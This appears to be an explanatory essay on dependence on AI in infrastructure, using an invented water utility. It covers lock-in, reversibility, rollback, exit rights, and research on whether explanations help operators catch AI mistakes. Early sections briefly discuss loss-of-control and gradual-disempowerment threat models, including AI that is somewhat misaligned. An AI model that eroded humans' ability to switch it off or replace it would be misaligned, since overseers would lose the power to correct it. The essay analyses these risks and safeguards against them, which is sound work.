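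*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. Barnett rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and rates societal dependence and public support for AI as difficult to reverse. Even an author who is very worried about losing control therefore doesn't treat dependence as strictly permanent. The ratings are his own judgement, and they concern AI development as a whole.

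Barnett also suggests that restraint should ideally leave existing AI systems running, which would make it cheaper. For infrastructure, this means a government could forbid new delegation to AI without switching off the systems that already run its pumps. But he argues that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so a government would not know how long it could wait.

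### Does dependence feed on itself?

Even if the first three premises are true, dependence might leave society in a difficult but stable position from which it could slowly recover. The argument for permanence therefore also relies on the claim that dependence reinforces itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. For instance, if AI traders change their electricity bids every few seconds, a human supervisor can't follow them, so the grid operator buys an AI to supervise them.

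Dependence on AI can reinforce itself and still level off. Suppose a utility delegates 100 decisions to AI, and this makes another 50 too fast for people to handle. Delegating those makes another 25 too fast, and so on, with the total approaching 200. If every 100 delegated decisions instead forced the utility to delegate another 110, the process would continue until there was nothing left to delegate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cycle without estimating its strength, so their account doesn't establish which case applies.

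A formal model of beliefs has the same kind of threshold. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), people and AI systems learn from one another while estimating some quantity. There are N agents, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> measure how much people and AI trust each other. The outcome changes at

(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> = 1.

With 101 agents, for example, the threshold is reached when both trust values are 0.1. In 15 simulated runs with the left side at 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every run. Something similar could happen in a control room if operators learn from the AI what a normal timetable looks like, and engineers retrain the AI on the timetables that operators accept. But the model is about beliefs and doesn't predict how dependent a waterworks will become.

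Kulveit and colleagues argue that this self-reinforcement also happens at a larger scale. Businesses can influence both the government that might restrain them and the public opinion that might restrain government, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, citizens depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

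*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* judges the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", although it treats one version of the threat, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, as distinct and worth some consideration. An obvious economic objection is that people who own shares in AI companies or receive a public income need not become poor when wages fall. This objection is strong against the prediction of poverty but weaker against the prediction of lost influence, because a citizen can receive a generous income from a government she cannot remove.

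### How long could it last?

Even runaway dependence might not be permanent, because institutions that looked immovable have often collapsed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values among past causes of instability. They then ask how these would be affected by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

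*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could make lock-in possible by preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. For most of history, people could pass on an institution's purpose only by word of mouth and later in writing, and successors could misunderstand or reinterpret it. AGI could make it possible to preserve entire minds, according to the paper. A regime might then ask a faithful copy of its founder what he wanted, centuries after his death, and use AI workers that don't age to carry it out.

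"Lock-in" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a water utility. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, in which AGI locks in a set of values if there is a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order and its values do not change. An AI system that schedules pumps falls far short of this. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore supports the claim that a political order could last extraordinarily long once somebody has built a dominant and stable institution, but it gives no reason to think that dependence on AI in waterworks would produce one. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a proponent of the broader view that AI could make societies stable for billions of years calls the earlier case for it "pretty hand-wavy".

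Some lasting arrangements are desirable, which is an objection to alarm about permanence more than to any premise of the argument. A railway gauge is useful because it stays the same, and a constitutional right is more valuable if a temporary majority can't remove it. Finnveden and colleagues likewise treat whether highly stable institutions would be good as a separate question.

Most arrangements of this kind are not locked in, because people can still change them through a demanding procedure. A few are meant to be permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect its guarantee of human dignity, and there are good reasons to defend that. The objection succeeds in such cases, but they involve principles that people have chosen to protect, and nobody has a comparable reason to make a pump scheduler permanent.

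### Which premise does each safeguard attack?

| Premise | Reversibility | Legibility | Human-operable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes operators to delegate | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, and it adds to the operator's costs |
| Delegation removes alternatives | Keeps records and connections that a replacement could use | Keeps knowledge of what a replacement must do | Keeps trained staff, tools and manual equipment |
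| A legal right to switch off becomes unusable | Gives the operator another system to move to | Helps a regulator judge whether switching off is safe | Keeps a minimum service running for a limited time |
| Dependence reinforces itself | Lets operators undo new links before others build on them | Lets people notice that dependence is growing | Slows the loss of skills in one service |

The three safeguards do little about competition. An operator that pays for a fallback has higher costs than a rival without one, so in a competitive market a rule would have to require both to have one. Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that mandate human oversight or limit AI's autonomy, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't.

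Of the three safeguards, a human-operable fallback deals most directly with the loss of alternatives, but only for as long as it can run. Suppose a water utility shows in a drill that its staff can operate all 60 pumping stations by hand for three days. It could then handle a failed software update or a short cyberattack. But the drill works because staff do overtime, postpone maintenance and use spare parts that the AI ordered. To manage without AI permanently, the utility would need permanent schedulers, a way to plan maintenance, a larger budget and suppliers that can also work without AI. If the city also wanted to remove AI from its hospitals and electricity supply, they would all compete for the same scarce workers.

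The utility could better test whether it can give up AI by running one district without it for a year, with ordinary shifts and a published cost. A three-day drill might even increase its dependence, if the drill reassures the board enough to delegate decisions to AI that it had so far kept for itself.

Surviving an outage is also different from keeping the power to change course. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can eventually recover from and permanent losses. A week without water could kill many people in a city that later recovers and chooses a different system, whereas lock-in might remove that choice without killing anyone.

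Manual fallbacks in infrastructure cannot prevent a political order from becoming entrenched. If a government lived on taxes from AI companies, watched its citizens with AI and needed few human soldiers or officials, its citizens would have no way to remove it, even if every waterworks in the country had manual controls and a well-trained crew. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens would have more influence if the government needed their work, but a crew that runs the pumps by hand for three days a year could withhold very little.

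## Reversibility: what it takes to undo a decision

A manager who calls her water utility's pump scheduler reversible may mean only that an operator can reload last week's timetable. Anyone can check the claim more closely by asking four questions:

- What state comes back: the earlier one, or an acceptable equivalent?
- Who can bring it back, and whose help do they need?
- What does that cost, counting any service lost during the change?
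- Until when can they still do it?

The answers depend a great deal on what went wrong. For the invented water utility they might be:

| What went wrong | State restored | By whom | Cost | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action: a bad timetable | Safe tank levels | The night operator | Some pumping at expensive hours | About twelve hours, when the tanks run low |
| Software: a faulty update | The previous version, with data it can read | The vendor, or the utility if it holds a copy | A day or two of manual scheduling | Until other systems have adapted to the new version |
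| Supplier: a doubled price | An equivalent service from a rival | The board, with the old vendor's cooperation | $30 million in the earlier example | While a rival exists and the records are readable |
| Harm to people: a clinic without water cancels dialysis | Often only treatment and compensation | The utility, the clinic, perhaps a court | Depends on the injury | For some injuries, never |

A utility can do very well on the top row and badly on all the others.

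Harm to people can become irreversible long before the decision that caused it does. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* (2025) proposes judging AI in digital identity and payment systems by the harm it might cause and whether that harm is reversible. A wrongly frozen bank account is a nuisance if the bank unfreezes it within an hour, but if that takes a month, the owner may have lost her flat, even though the bank's records are now correct.

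### Collingridge's test for a correctable decision

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his test: people must be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake must impose only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. Collingridge called such a decision "corrigible". The word here describes the decision, not whether an AI accepts being shut down.

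Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out the properties that he looked for:

- Flexibility: other technical options remain available.
- Insensitivity to error: people find and fix a wrong choice so fast that it makes little difference to the final result.
- Controllability: people can redirect the technology effectively, cheaply and in time.
- Low control cost: applying a remedy to a mistaken decision is cheap.
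- Low fixed cost: if nobody knows the control cost in advance, the better choice is the option with less money sunk in it.

Collingridge also listed warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. By these criteria, 60 separate station controllers that a utility can replace one at a time are better than one central system that needs all the stations at once. The central system may still be cheaper to run, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility often means giving up economies of scale.

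Croy objects that nobody can follow this advice when a technology is new. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, so nobody could have worked out which car design was cheapest to correct. Developers also can't spend their whole budget on detecting errors, and to decide how much to spend, they need the kind of forecast that Collingridge said was impossible. Croy concludes that at least some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be correctable.

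This is a good objection to always choosing the most correctable option. The objection is weaker for a pump scheduler, because the utility can get a quote for maintaining its hand controls. The utility still has to decide whether they are worth the money.

### What a way back is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out how to value being able to change a decision later. Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or wait. It can't restore the wilderness once it builds, but if it waits, it may learn how much the wilderness is worth and can still build later. Waiting therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

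The OECD defines the economic term quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the commitment is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

Suppose a utility has installed an AI controller and is deciding whether to scrap its manual layer, meaning the hand controls and the staff who can use them. A sound controller gains the utility $100 million. An unsound one loses it $300 million if the manual layer is gone, but only $50 million if staff can take over. Keeping the layer costs $15 million whether or not the controller is sound.

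| | AI is sound | AI is unsound | Average if 20% likely to be unsound | Average if 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the manual layer | 100 | −300 | 20 | 80 |
| Keep the manual layer | 85 | −65 | 55 | 77.5 |

If there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is unsound, the utility should keep the layer, because the expected value is 55 with it and 20 without it. If the utility kept the layer but never found out that the AI was unsound, it would still lose the 300, and the expected value would be only 5. The quasi-option value is the difference between 55 and 5, which is 50, well above the upkeep of 15.

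If the chance of unsoundness is *p*, the layer is worth 250*p* to the utility before upkeep. At 5 percent, that is 12.5, which is less than the upkeep of 15, so the utility gains by scrapping the layer. Keeping it breaks even at 6 percent.

But the utility may not bear the whole loss. Suppose an AI failure would also cost residents and hospitals 200, and the manual layer would prevent this. The layer is then worth 450*p* to the utility and the public combined, or 22.5 at a 5 percent chance of failure, so it should stay. If the chance is between about 3.3 and 6 percent, a utility that counts only its own losses will scrap a layer that is worth keeping for society as a whole. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for environmental resources, where private decision-makers invest more in development than is best for society. Someone other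 than the utility may therefore have to require the layer or pay for it.

The layer's value also depends on how often staff recognise an unsound AI in time. If they do so only half the time, the layer is worth half as much. At a 10 percent chance of unsoundness, its value to the utility falls from 25 to 12.5, which no longer covers the upkeep.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption often fails for AI, because a utility learns much of what it needs to know about a controller by running it. Refusing to install the AI could preserve the utility's options but teach it little. This problem doesn't arise when the utility is deciding whether to keep or scrap the manual layer, because the AI runs either way and scrapping the layer is the irreversible step.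 The argument therefore supports installing the AI and keeping the manual layer more strongly than it supports waiting to install the AI.

Nobody knows the chance that a new controller is unsound, and the figures here are invented. A board can still use the break-even point, because it may be fairly sure that the chance is above 6 percent without knowing whether it is 10 or 25 percent.

### Staged rollout, parallel running and rollback

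Engineers can make a change easier to undo by rolling it out in stages. A utility might let the AI run three stations, then fifteen, then all 60, and stop if something goes wrong. Lindfors, the Finnish network manager, told ETN that he expects operators to expand AI's authority in a similar way, starting with tasks whose possible effects they can contain and loosening the limits as things work.

The British bank TSB shows the risk of moving everything at once. In April 2018 it transferred most of its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend. Many lost access to their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A staged rollout would probably have exposed many of the faults while they affected fewer people, though it can miss faults that appear only at full scale. For example, 60 pumping stations that start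 at the same cheap hour could overload the local electricity supply, even if three cause no trouble.

In parallel running, the old system keeps working beside the new one. For a pump scheduler, this is more useful for reversing the change than for testing the new system, because the old system still has current data and staff who use it every day. The utility has to pay for both systems, and it loses the benefit if staff stop feeding data to the old one.

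Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the software. It works best when the software keeps no records and nothing else has adapted to it, as with a screen that displays tank levels. It fails when the rest of the world has moved on:

- Data may have changed. If the new version has stored a week of bills in a format that the old one can't read, going back loses the week.
- Contracts may have changed. A utility that has bought electricity to match the AI's timetable may owe penalties if it returns to the old one.
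- Physical states may have changed. Old software won't refill a tank that has run dry.

Rollback can spread a fault. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was running new code on only seven of its eight servers. Incoming orders carried a signal meant for the new code, but on the eighth server the signal triggered an obsolete function that sent out a flood of unwanted trades. Staff responded by removing the new code from the other seven servers. The old code had worked before, but incoming orders now carried the signal, so those servers began to misfire too. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

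Besides asking for an undo plan before each change, Lindfors imagines a monitoring system that detects the harmful results of an AI's change and another AI that restores the network. This would speed up recovery from a bad network setting, but it wouldn't bring back the lost week of bills. Rehearsing a rollback with current data and live connections is a better test than checking that a backup copy exists.

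### Getting nuclear waste back

Nuclear waste agencies have had to think about reversibility over much longer periods. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) distinguishes reversibility, the ability in principle to reverse decisions taken while building and filling a repository, from retrievability, the ability in principle to recover waste already inside. A country could reverse its decision to dispose of waste underground and stop sending more, but be unable to afford to remove what it had already buried.

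The agency, which belongs to the OECD, describes six stages in what it calls the R-scale:

1. The waste is in storage, before disposal.
2. It is in an underground disposal cell.
3. Workers have sealed the cell.
4. They have sealed the surrounding zone, including its access galleries.
5. They have closed the repository.
6. In the distant future, the packages slowly degrade.

Retrieving the waste gets harder and more expensive at each stage, while safety depends less on people and more on rock and seals. Designers can keep the waste retrievable for longer by using more durable containers or backfill that is easier to remove, or by waiting longer before closing the galleries. They aim to keep the effort reasonable if a later generation decides that it needs to remove the waste.

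The agency recommends "hold points", where a decision-maker stops, considers whether to reverse earlier decisions, and records the result. People should agree on the criteria beforehand, because an improvised reversal can look arbitrary and create mistrust. A water utility could have a hold point before a contractor removes the first control panel, with a list of what the AI must have done by then.

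A 2006 French act requires a deep repository for radioactive waste to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess and change earlier choices. Reviews must take place at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise final closure. France has not yet put waste into its planned repository, so these provisions remain untested.

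Germany's Asse salt mine offers some evidence of how long it can take to undo a decision. In 2013 Germany decided by law to remove about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste from the mine, where water is leaking in. The operator planned to start lifting them out in 2033, twenty years later.

The case for delay is stronger for scrapping an AI-managed service's manual layer than for sealing a repository. Sealing a repository protects people even if nobody is left to watch over it, while scrapping a manual layer usually saves money without making the service any safer.

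### The right to leave a supplier

Two European Union laws are meant to keep suppliers replaceable. One is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the company must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. It must identify alternatives and be able to move the service and its data to another supplier, or back in-house, without disrupting its business. The contract must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

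Since September 2025, the Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar services the right to switch suppliers with at most two months' notice. The supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

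These rules would help with some of the water utility's problems. If its scheduler ran in a vendor's cloud, the utility would be entitled to its water-demand records in a usable format. But the Data Act lets the vendor keep its trade secrets, so the utility probably couldn't take the trained model. Services built mostly for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges and from some of the compatibility rules, and a scheduler fitted to one city's pipes might count as one. Software that runs on the utility's own computers may not be covered by the switching rules at all.

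DORA better addresses who can carry out the change, because testing an exit requires a company to find people who can do it. Neither law requires anyone to be able to run the service without AI, so a bank could comply by moving from one AI supplier to another.

### Britain's copper telephone network

The retirement of Britain's analogue telephone network involves no AI, but it shows how removing an old system can be the irreversible step. The network is due to close on 31 January 2027 (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). Openreach, the BT company that maintains most of the lines, announced the closure in 2017 and first planned it for the end of 2025. IT Pro's *Time is running out to switch to digital phone lines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to concern about telecare.

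Telecare includes the pendant alarms that many old and disabled people wear to call a monitoring centre, often through the home telephone line. Some of these alarms don't work properly on digital lines. Copper lines also carried their own power, so an ordinary telephone kept working in a power cut, whereas a digital line needs mains electricity at the customer's end. IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls* reports that vulnerable customers will get a free battery that lasts an hour or more. Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, called this "simply not adequate", because storms there can cut off power, internet and mobile signal together.

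Between August 2022 and December 2023, Virgin Media failed to identify some telecare customers properly and disconnected others who had not responded to its messages about the move from its old network. Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, found that this put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm, and fined the company £23.8 million. While a line was disconnected, the customer's alarm could not reach the monitoring centre. Virgin Media could reconnect the line, but that would not have helped somebody who had fallen in the meantime. The company now keeps trying to contact customers who don't respond instead of disconnecting them, which it can do only while the old network still works.

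Most lines have moved. UA.News' *UK minister urges operators to protect vulnerable subscribers* (2026), citing City A.M., reports that 1.4 million of 35.2 million lines had yet to move less than two months before the deadline. IT Pro reports that Openreach's own count is around a million, including 300,000 at business premises. The counts may cover different networks, since Virgin Media O2 and the Hull operator KCOM will close theirs later in 2027.

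The remaining lines are among the hardest to move. Some serve lift telephones, fire alarms or industrial equipment, and their owners may have forgotten the lines exist. Households that miss the deadline can get a temporary emergency voice service, for which Openreach will charge providers at least £35 a month. Jackson says business lines won't have the same protection and could lose service suddenly.

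There are good reasons to close the copper network: it is old, it fails more often, and spare parts are scarce. But some of this decline followed from the decision to replace it. In WiredGov's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* (2026), the Digital Poverty Alliance, a charity, says that investment in copper slowed in favour of fibre and left the old network less resilient. Openreach has also roughly doubled the rental price of old lines since 2025. A fallback can therefore become unreliable and expensive years before anyone switches it off.

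The fallback for a retired system may later be retired too. When BT planned to close its 3G mobile network, it described the older 2G network as a fallback for calls and texts. TelecomTalk's *Ofcom Says 1.3 Million UK 4G and 5G Customers May Need a Fix* (2026) reports that operators will start closing 2G in 2029 and that at least 2.6 million devices still rely on it.

### Reversing an irreversible ledger

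Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money and small programs, is the opposite case, because its users reversed something that was supposed to be final. In 2016 thousands of people put money into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The program sent out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used another program to request the same withdrawal repeatedly before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million.

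The DAO's rules held the stolen ether in a separate account for about four weeks before the thief could spend it. Developers used the time to write a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the fund's ether to a program from which investors could claim their money back. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. Everybody else's payments since the theft stood, because the new software did not rewind the ledger.

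The reversal worked because the developers only had to restore the investors' balances, a fairly small community could agree to install new software, and the stolen money was still in a known place. If the attacker had spread it among thousands of traders, reversing the theft would have taken money from people who had done nothing wrong.

The change caused a lasting split. People who believed that no one should rewrite the ledger kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. An informal poll had shown 87 percent support for the change, but holders of only about 5 percent of all ether took part.

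A technical rule against reversal therefore doesn't bind people who can agree to replace it, but nobody can rely on such agreement. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled code shared by hundreds of Ethereum wallets, which froze more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the community did not provide one. A hospital is in much the same position if it needs its supplier, regulator and software vendor to agree before it can leave an AI system.

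### When reversibility costs too much

The ability to reverse a decision costs money every year, even when nobody uses it. If the chance of unsoundness were 5 percent and there were no public loss, the utility in the worked case would be wasting money on its manual layer. More generally, Croy argues that mistakes are certain but may be too small or too rare to justify the cost of preparing for them.

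A trial before the AI takes over also delays the controller's benefits. If the controller's gain of 100 arrives evenly over ten years, a two-year trial gives up 20 when the controller is sound. With a 5 percent chance that the controller is unsound, the trial gives up 19 on average. That is more than the expected loss of 15 it would avoid even if it caught every unsound controller. At a 20 percent chance, such a trial would avoid an expected loss of 60 and give up 16, so it would be well worth running.

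An easy exit can weaken the commitment of both vendor and staff. A vendor whose customer can leave at two months' notice has less reason to spend a year fitting its software to that customer's pipes. Staff who expect the old system to return may not bother to learn the new one. The utility can reassure the vendor by agreeing to repay part of the investment if the utility leaves early, which also makes the cost of switching known in advance. The staff problem is harder, because the people who keep the old system usable are often the ones who need to master the new one.

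Attackers can also exploit mechanisms for undoing decisions. After the DAO theft, Ethereum's developers first proposed a milder change that would have blocked transactions involving the stolen money. They abandoned it when researchers showed that attackers could exploit the new rule to overload the network at almost no cost. In 2024 the security researcher Alon Leviev showed that he could secretly return fully updated Windows computers to older versions with known security holes. The Nuclear Energy Agency likewise accepts that physical security limits how retrievable waste should be, since making waste easier for a future government to retrieve may also make it easier to steal.

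Operators can reduce this risk by requiring a second expert to check each change and each rollback. Lindfors says some critical sites already do this for changes. Some phone makers block old versions of their software after fixing a serious security hole. This keeps attackers from reopening the hole, but it also stops owners from going back when the new version is faulty.

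## Legibility: who must understand the system, and whether explanations help them

Someone has to notice that a decision was bad before anyone can reverse it, and know what a system does before anyone can replace it. Both require the system to be legible, which always depends on who needs to understand it and for what task.

### Four people and four tests

A utility can test legibility by giving people a task and seeing whether they succeed. For the invented water utility's pump scheduler, the tests might be:

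| Who | Task | What would help | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night operator | Spot a faulty timetable before the tanks run low | Predicted tank levels, with unusual ones marked | Finds nine of ten planted faults within ten minutes |
| Engineer | Build a replacement | The system's goals, limits, data formats and unwritten habits | Builds a substitute that runs one district for a month |
| Auditor | Check that the system follows the rules | Complete logs, and permission to run test cases | Finds a breach that a colleague has hidden in a year of records |
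| Resident | Contest poor water pressure | How the AI treats her district, and what would have changed its decision | States a complaint specific enough for the utility to answer |

Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. An operator may be very good at spotting faulty timetables even if no engineer could rebuild the system that produces them. The utility would then be fairly safe from an outage but exposed to lock-in.

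Information that helps with one task can hinder another. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent whose developers built a display that replays each of its decisions step by step. They consider this detail essential for validating the agent but an unnecessary burden on controllers during routine work. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) reports that developers need to know about a model's data and internal operations, while air traffic controllers mainly need explanations in terms of their own work, preferably at quiet moments. In AI-run buildings, according to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026), facility managers have to explain failures to tenants and regulators, but plain-language summaries and simple dashboards serve occupants better.

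An auditor or a resident may get more from a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision. For example, a resident might learn that her water pressure would have been normal if electricity had cost 10 percent less that evening. She could then make a specific complaint, whether or not the law entitles her to an explanation. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) suggests counterfactual explanations for experts who assess AI air traffic agents.

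### What people confuse with legibility

Several other properties can make a system more legible, but a system can have any of them and still fail one of the four tests:

- Simplicity means having few parts or rules. Even if all 60 controllers follow one short rule, nobody can tell from reading it whether the pumps will start together.
- Predictability means that people can tell what the system will do. An operator may know that a certain tank always fills at three in the morning without knowing that the reason is cheap electricity, so a new tariff will surprise her.
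- Documentation is a written description of the system. It may be out of date, or too long for anyone to use at night.
- An interpretable model is one whose own calculation people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum with a few terms.
- An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that people can't read. One common method changes the inputs slightly, watches how the output moves, and reports which inputs mattered most for that decision.

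CISA and its partners make a related distinction between "explainability", which means making the reasons behind an individual decision understandable, and "transparency", which means openness about how the whole system was developed and works. The night operator mostly needs explainability, while the engineer who has to build a replacement needs transparency.

The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" in almost the opposite sense. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a state makes its *society* legible by giving people permanent surnames, mapping their fields and standardising weights and measures, so that distant officials can tax and conscript people. Scott's best-known example is German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that officials could count easily. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse because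 the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy.

One of the two kinds of legibility can increase while the other decreases. Smart meters can show a water utility when each household showers without showing the household how the AI sets its water pressure. Scott's foresters also show the risk of making a system easier to understand by ignoring awkward details. A scheduler that treats a dialysis clinic as an average customer is simpler to explain, but it may leave the clinic without water.

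### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models instead of black boxes. A black box is a model whose workings people can't read because it is too complicated or secret.

Rudin's main objection is that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black-box model it describes. If it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

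She also disputes that people have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her example is predicting which defendants police will arrest again within two years. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from a Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can read those rules and object that one of them counts against a defendant for being a young man.

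Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably a model that people can read. She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. Water demand depends largely on the hour, the weekday, the season and the temperature, so a readable forecast might well be as accurate as an opaque one, and the utility should at least ask the vendor to try. It is weaker for images, sound and text, where large neural networks do much better than short rules. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that show which training examples a new picture resembles, but nobody has built a readable equivalent of a large language model.

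Earlier in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against general demands for explainable AI in medicine, because medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown that it was effective. London prefers careful evidence that a system is accurate to an account of its reasoning. For day-to-day service, this is reasonable if the trials resemble the conditions the system will face. But an engineer can't learn how to build another pump scheduler from a trial showing that the current one works, so London's argument is a much weaker answer to worries about lock-in.

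In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton questioned whether models called "interpretable" are easy to understand. He pointed out that a model that adds up thousands of terms may be no easier to follow than a small neural network. His argument leaves open whether people catch more mistakes when a model is short and readable, which researchers can test.

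### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight, and whether participants saw its full arithmetic or only its answer.

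In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's arithmetic were much better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was too high. People who could see this arithmetic corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The harm was fairly small. Judging by the published test statistics, showing the arithmetic accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in how far people corrected the price, and about 3 percent in a repeat of the experiment with 750 people and lower prices. By the same calculation, showing the two-feature arithmetic accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in how well people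 guessed the model's predictions.

The later experiments suggest that people had too much to look at. When 1,000 new participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, the researchers added a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic essentially disappeared. A control-room display that marks unusual tank levels might therefore help operators more than one that lists the model's weights.

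The model improved participants' estimates for ordinary apartments, but those who had it overpriced the unusual three-bathroom apartment more than those who didn't. This is a concern for infrastructure, because a utility most needs its operators' judgement when conditions are unusual. However, the participants were members of the public, and an experienced scheduler might notice a comparable anomaly in their own system.

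### Explanations often make people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested after-the-fact explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, final version 2021). About 1,600 online participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test. They received advice, sometimes with an explanation, from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

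More agreement with the AI can be good, since people should accept good advice. A better measure compares people's answers before and after they see the AI's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, measures how often people switch answers when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

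Suppose an operator and an AI initially disagree in 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and she switches to its answer in 15. She is right in the other 10, and holds firm in 4, so she ends up right in 19 cases overall. If an explanation makes her switch in 18 of the 20 but hold firm in only 2 of the 10, she ends up right in 20 cases but catches half as many of the AI's mistakes. The utility is worse off if one of the two mistakes she no longer catches empties a hospital's tank.

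Experiments with simulated military tasks had similar results. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) tested an automated aid that was right 87 percent of the time. Participants agreed with it in 71 percent of the cases where it was wrong. An explanation raised their trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they accepted wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) found that novices who could see more about an unreliable system's advice were less likely to reject correct advice, but no less likely to accept wrong advice.

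One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make people think before they see its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose an ingredient that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

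Deciding first also takes a lot of time. A night operator who has to write 60 pump timetables before she sees the AI's gains little from the AI. She could instead write a timetable for one randomly chosen station each night and compare it with the AI's, which would also give her some practice.

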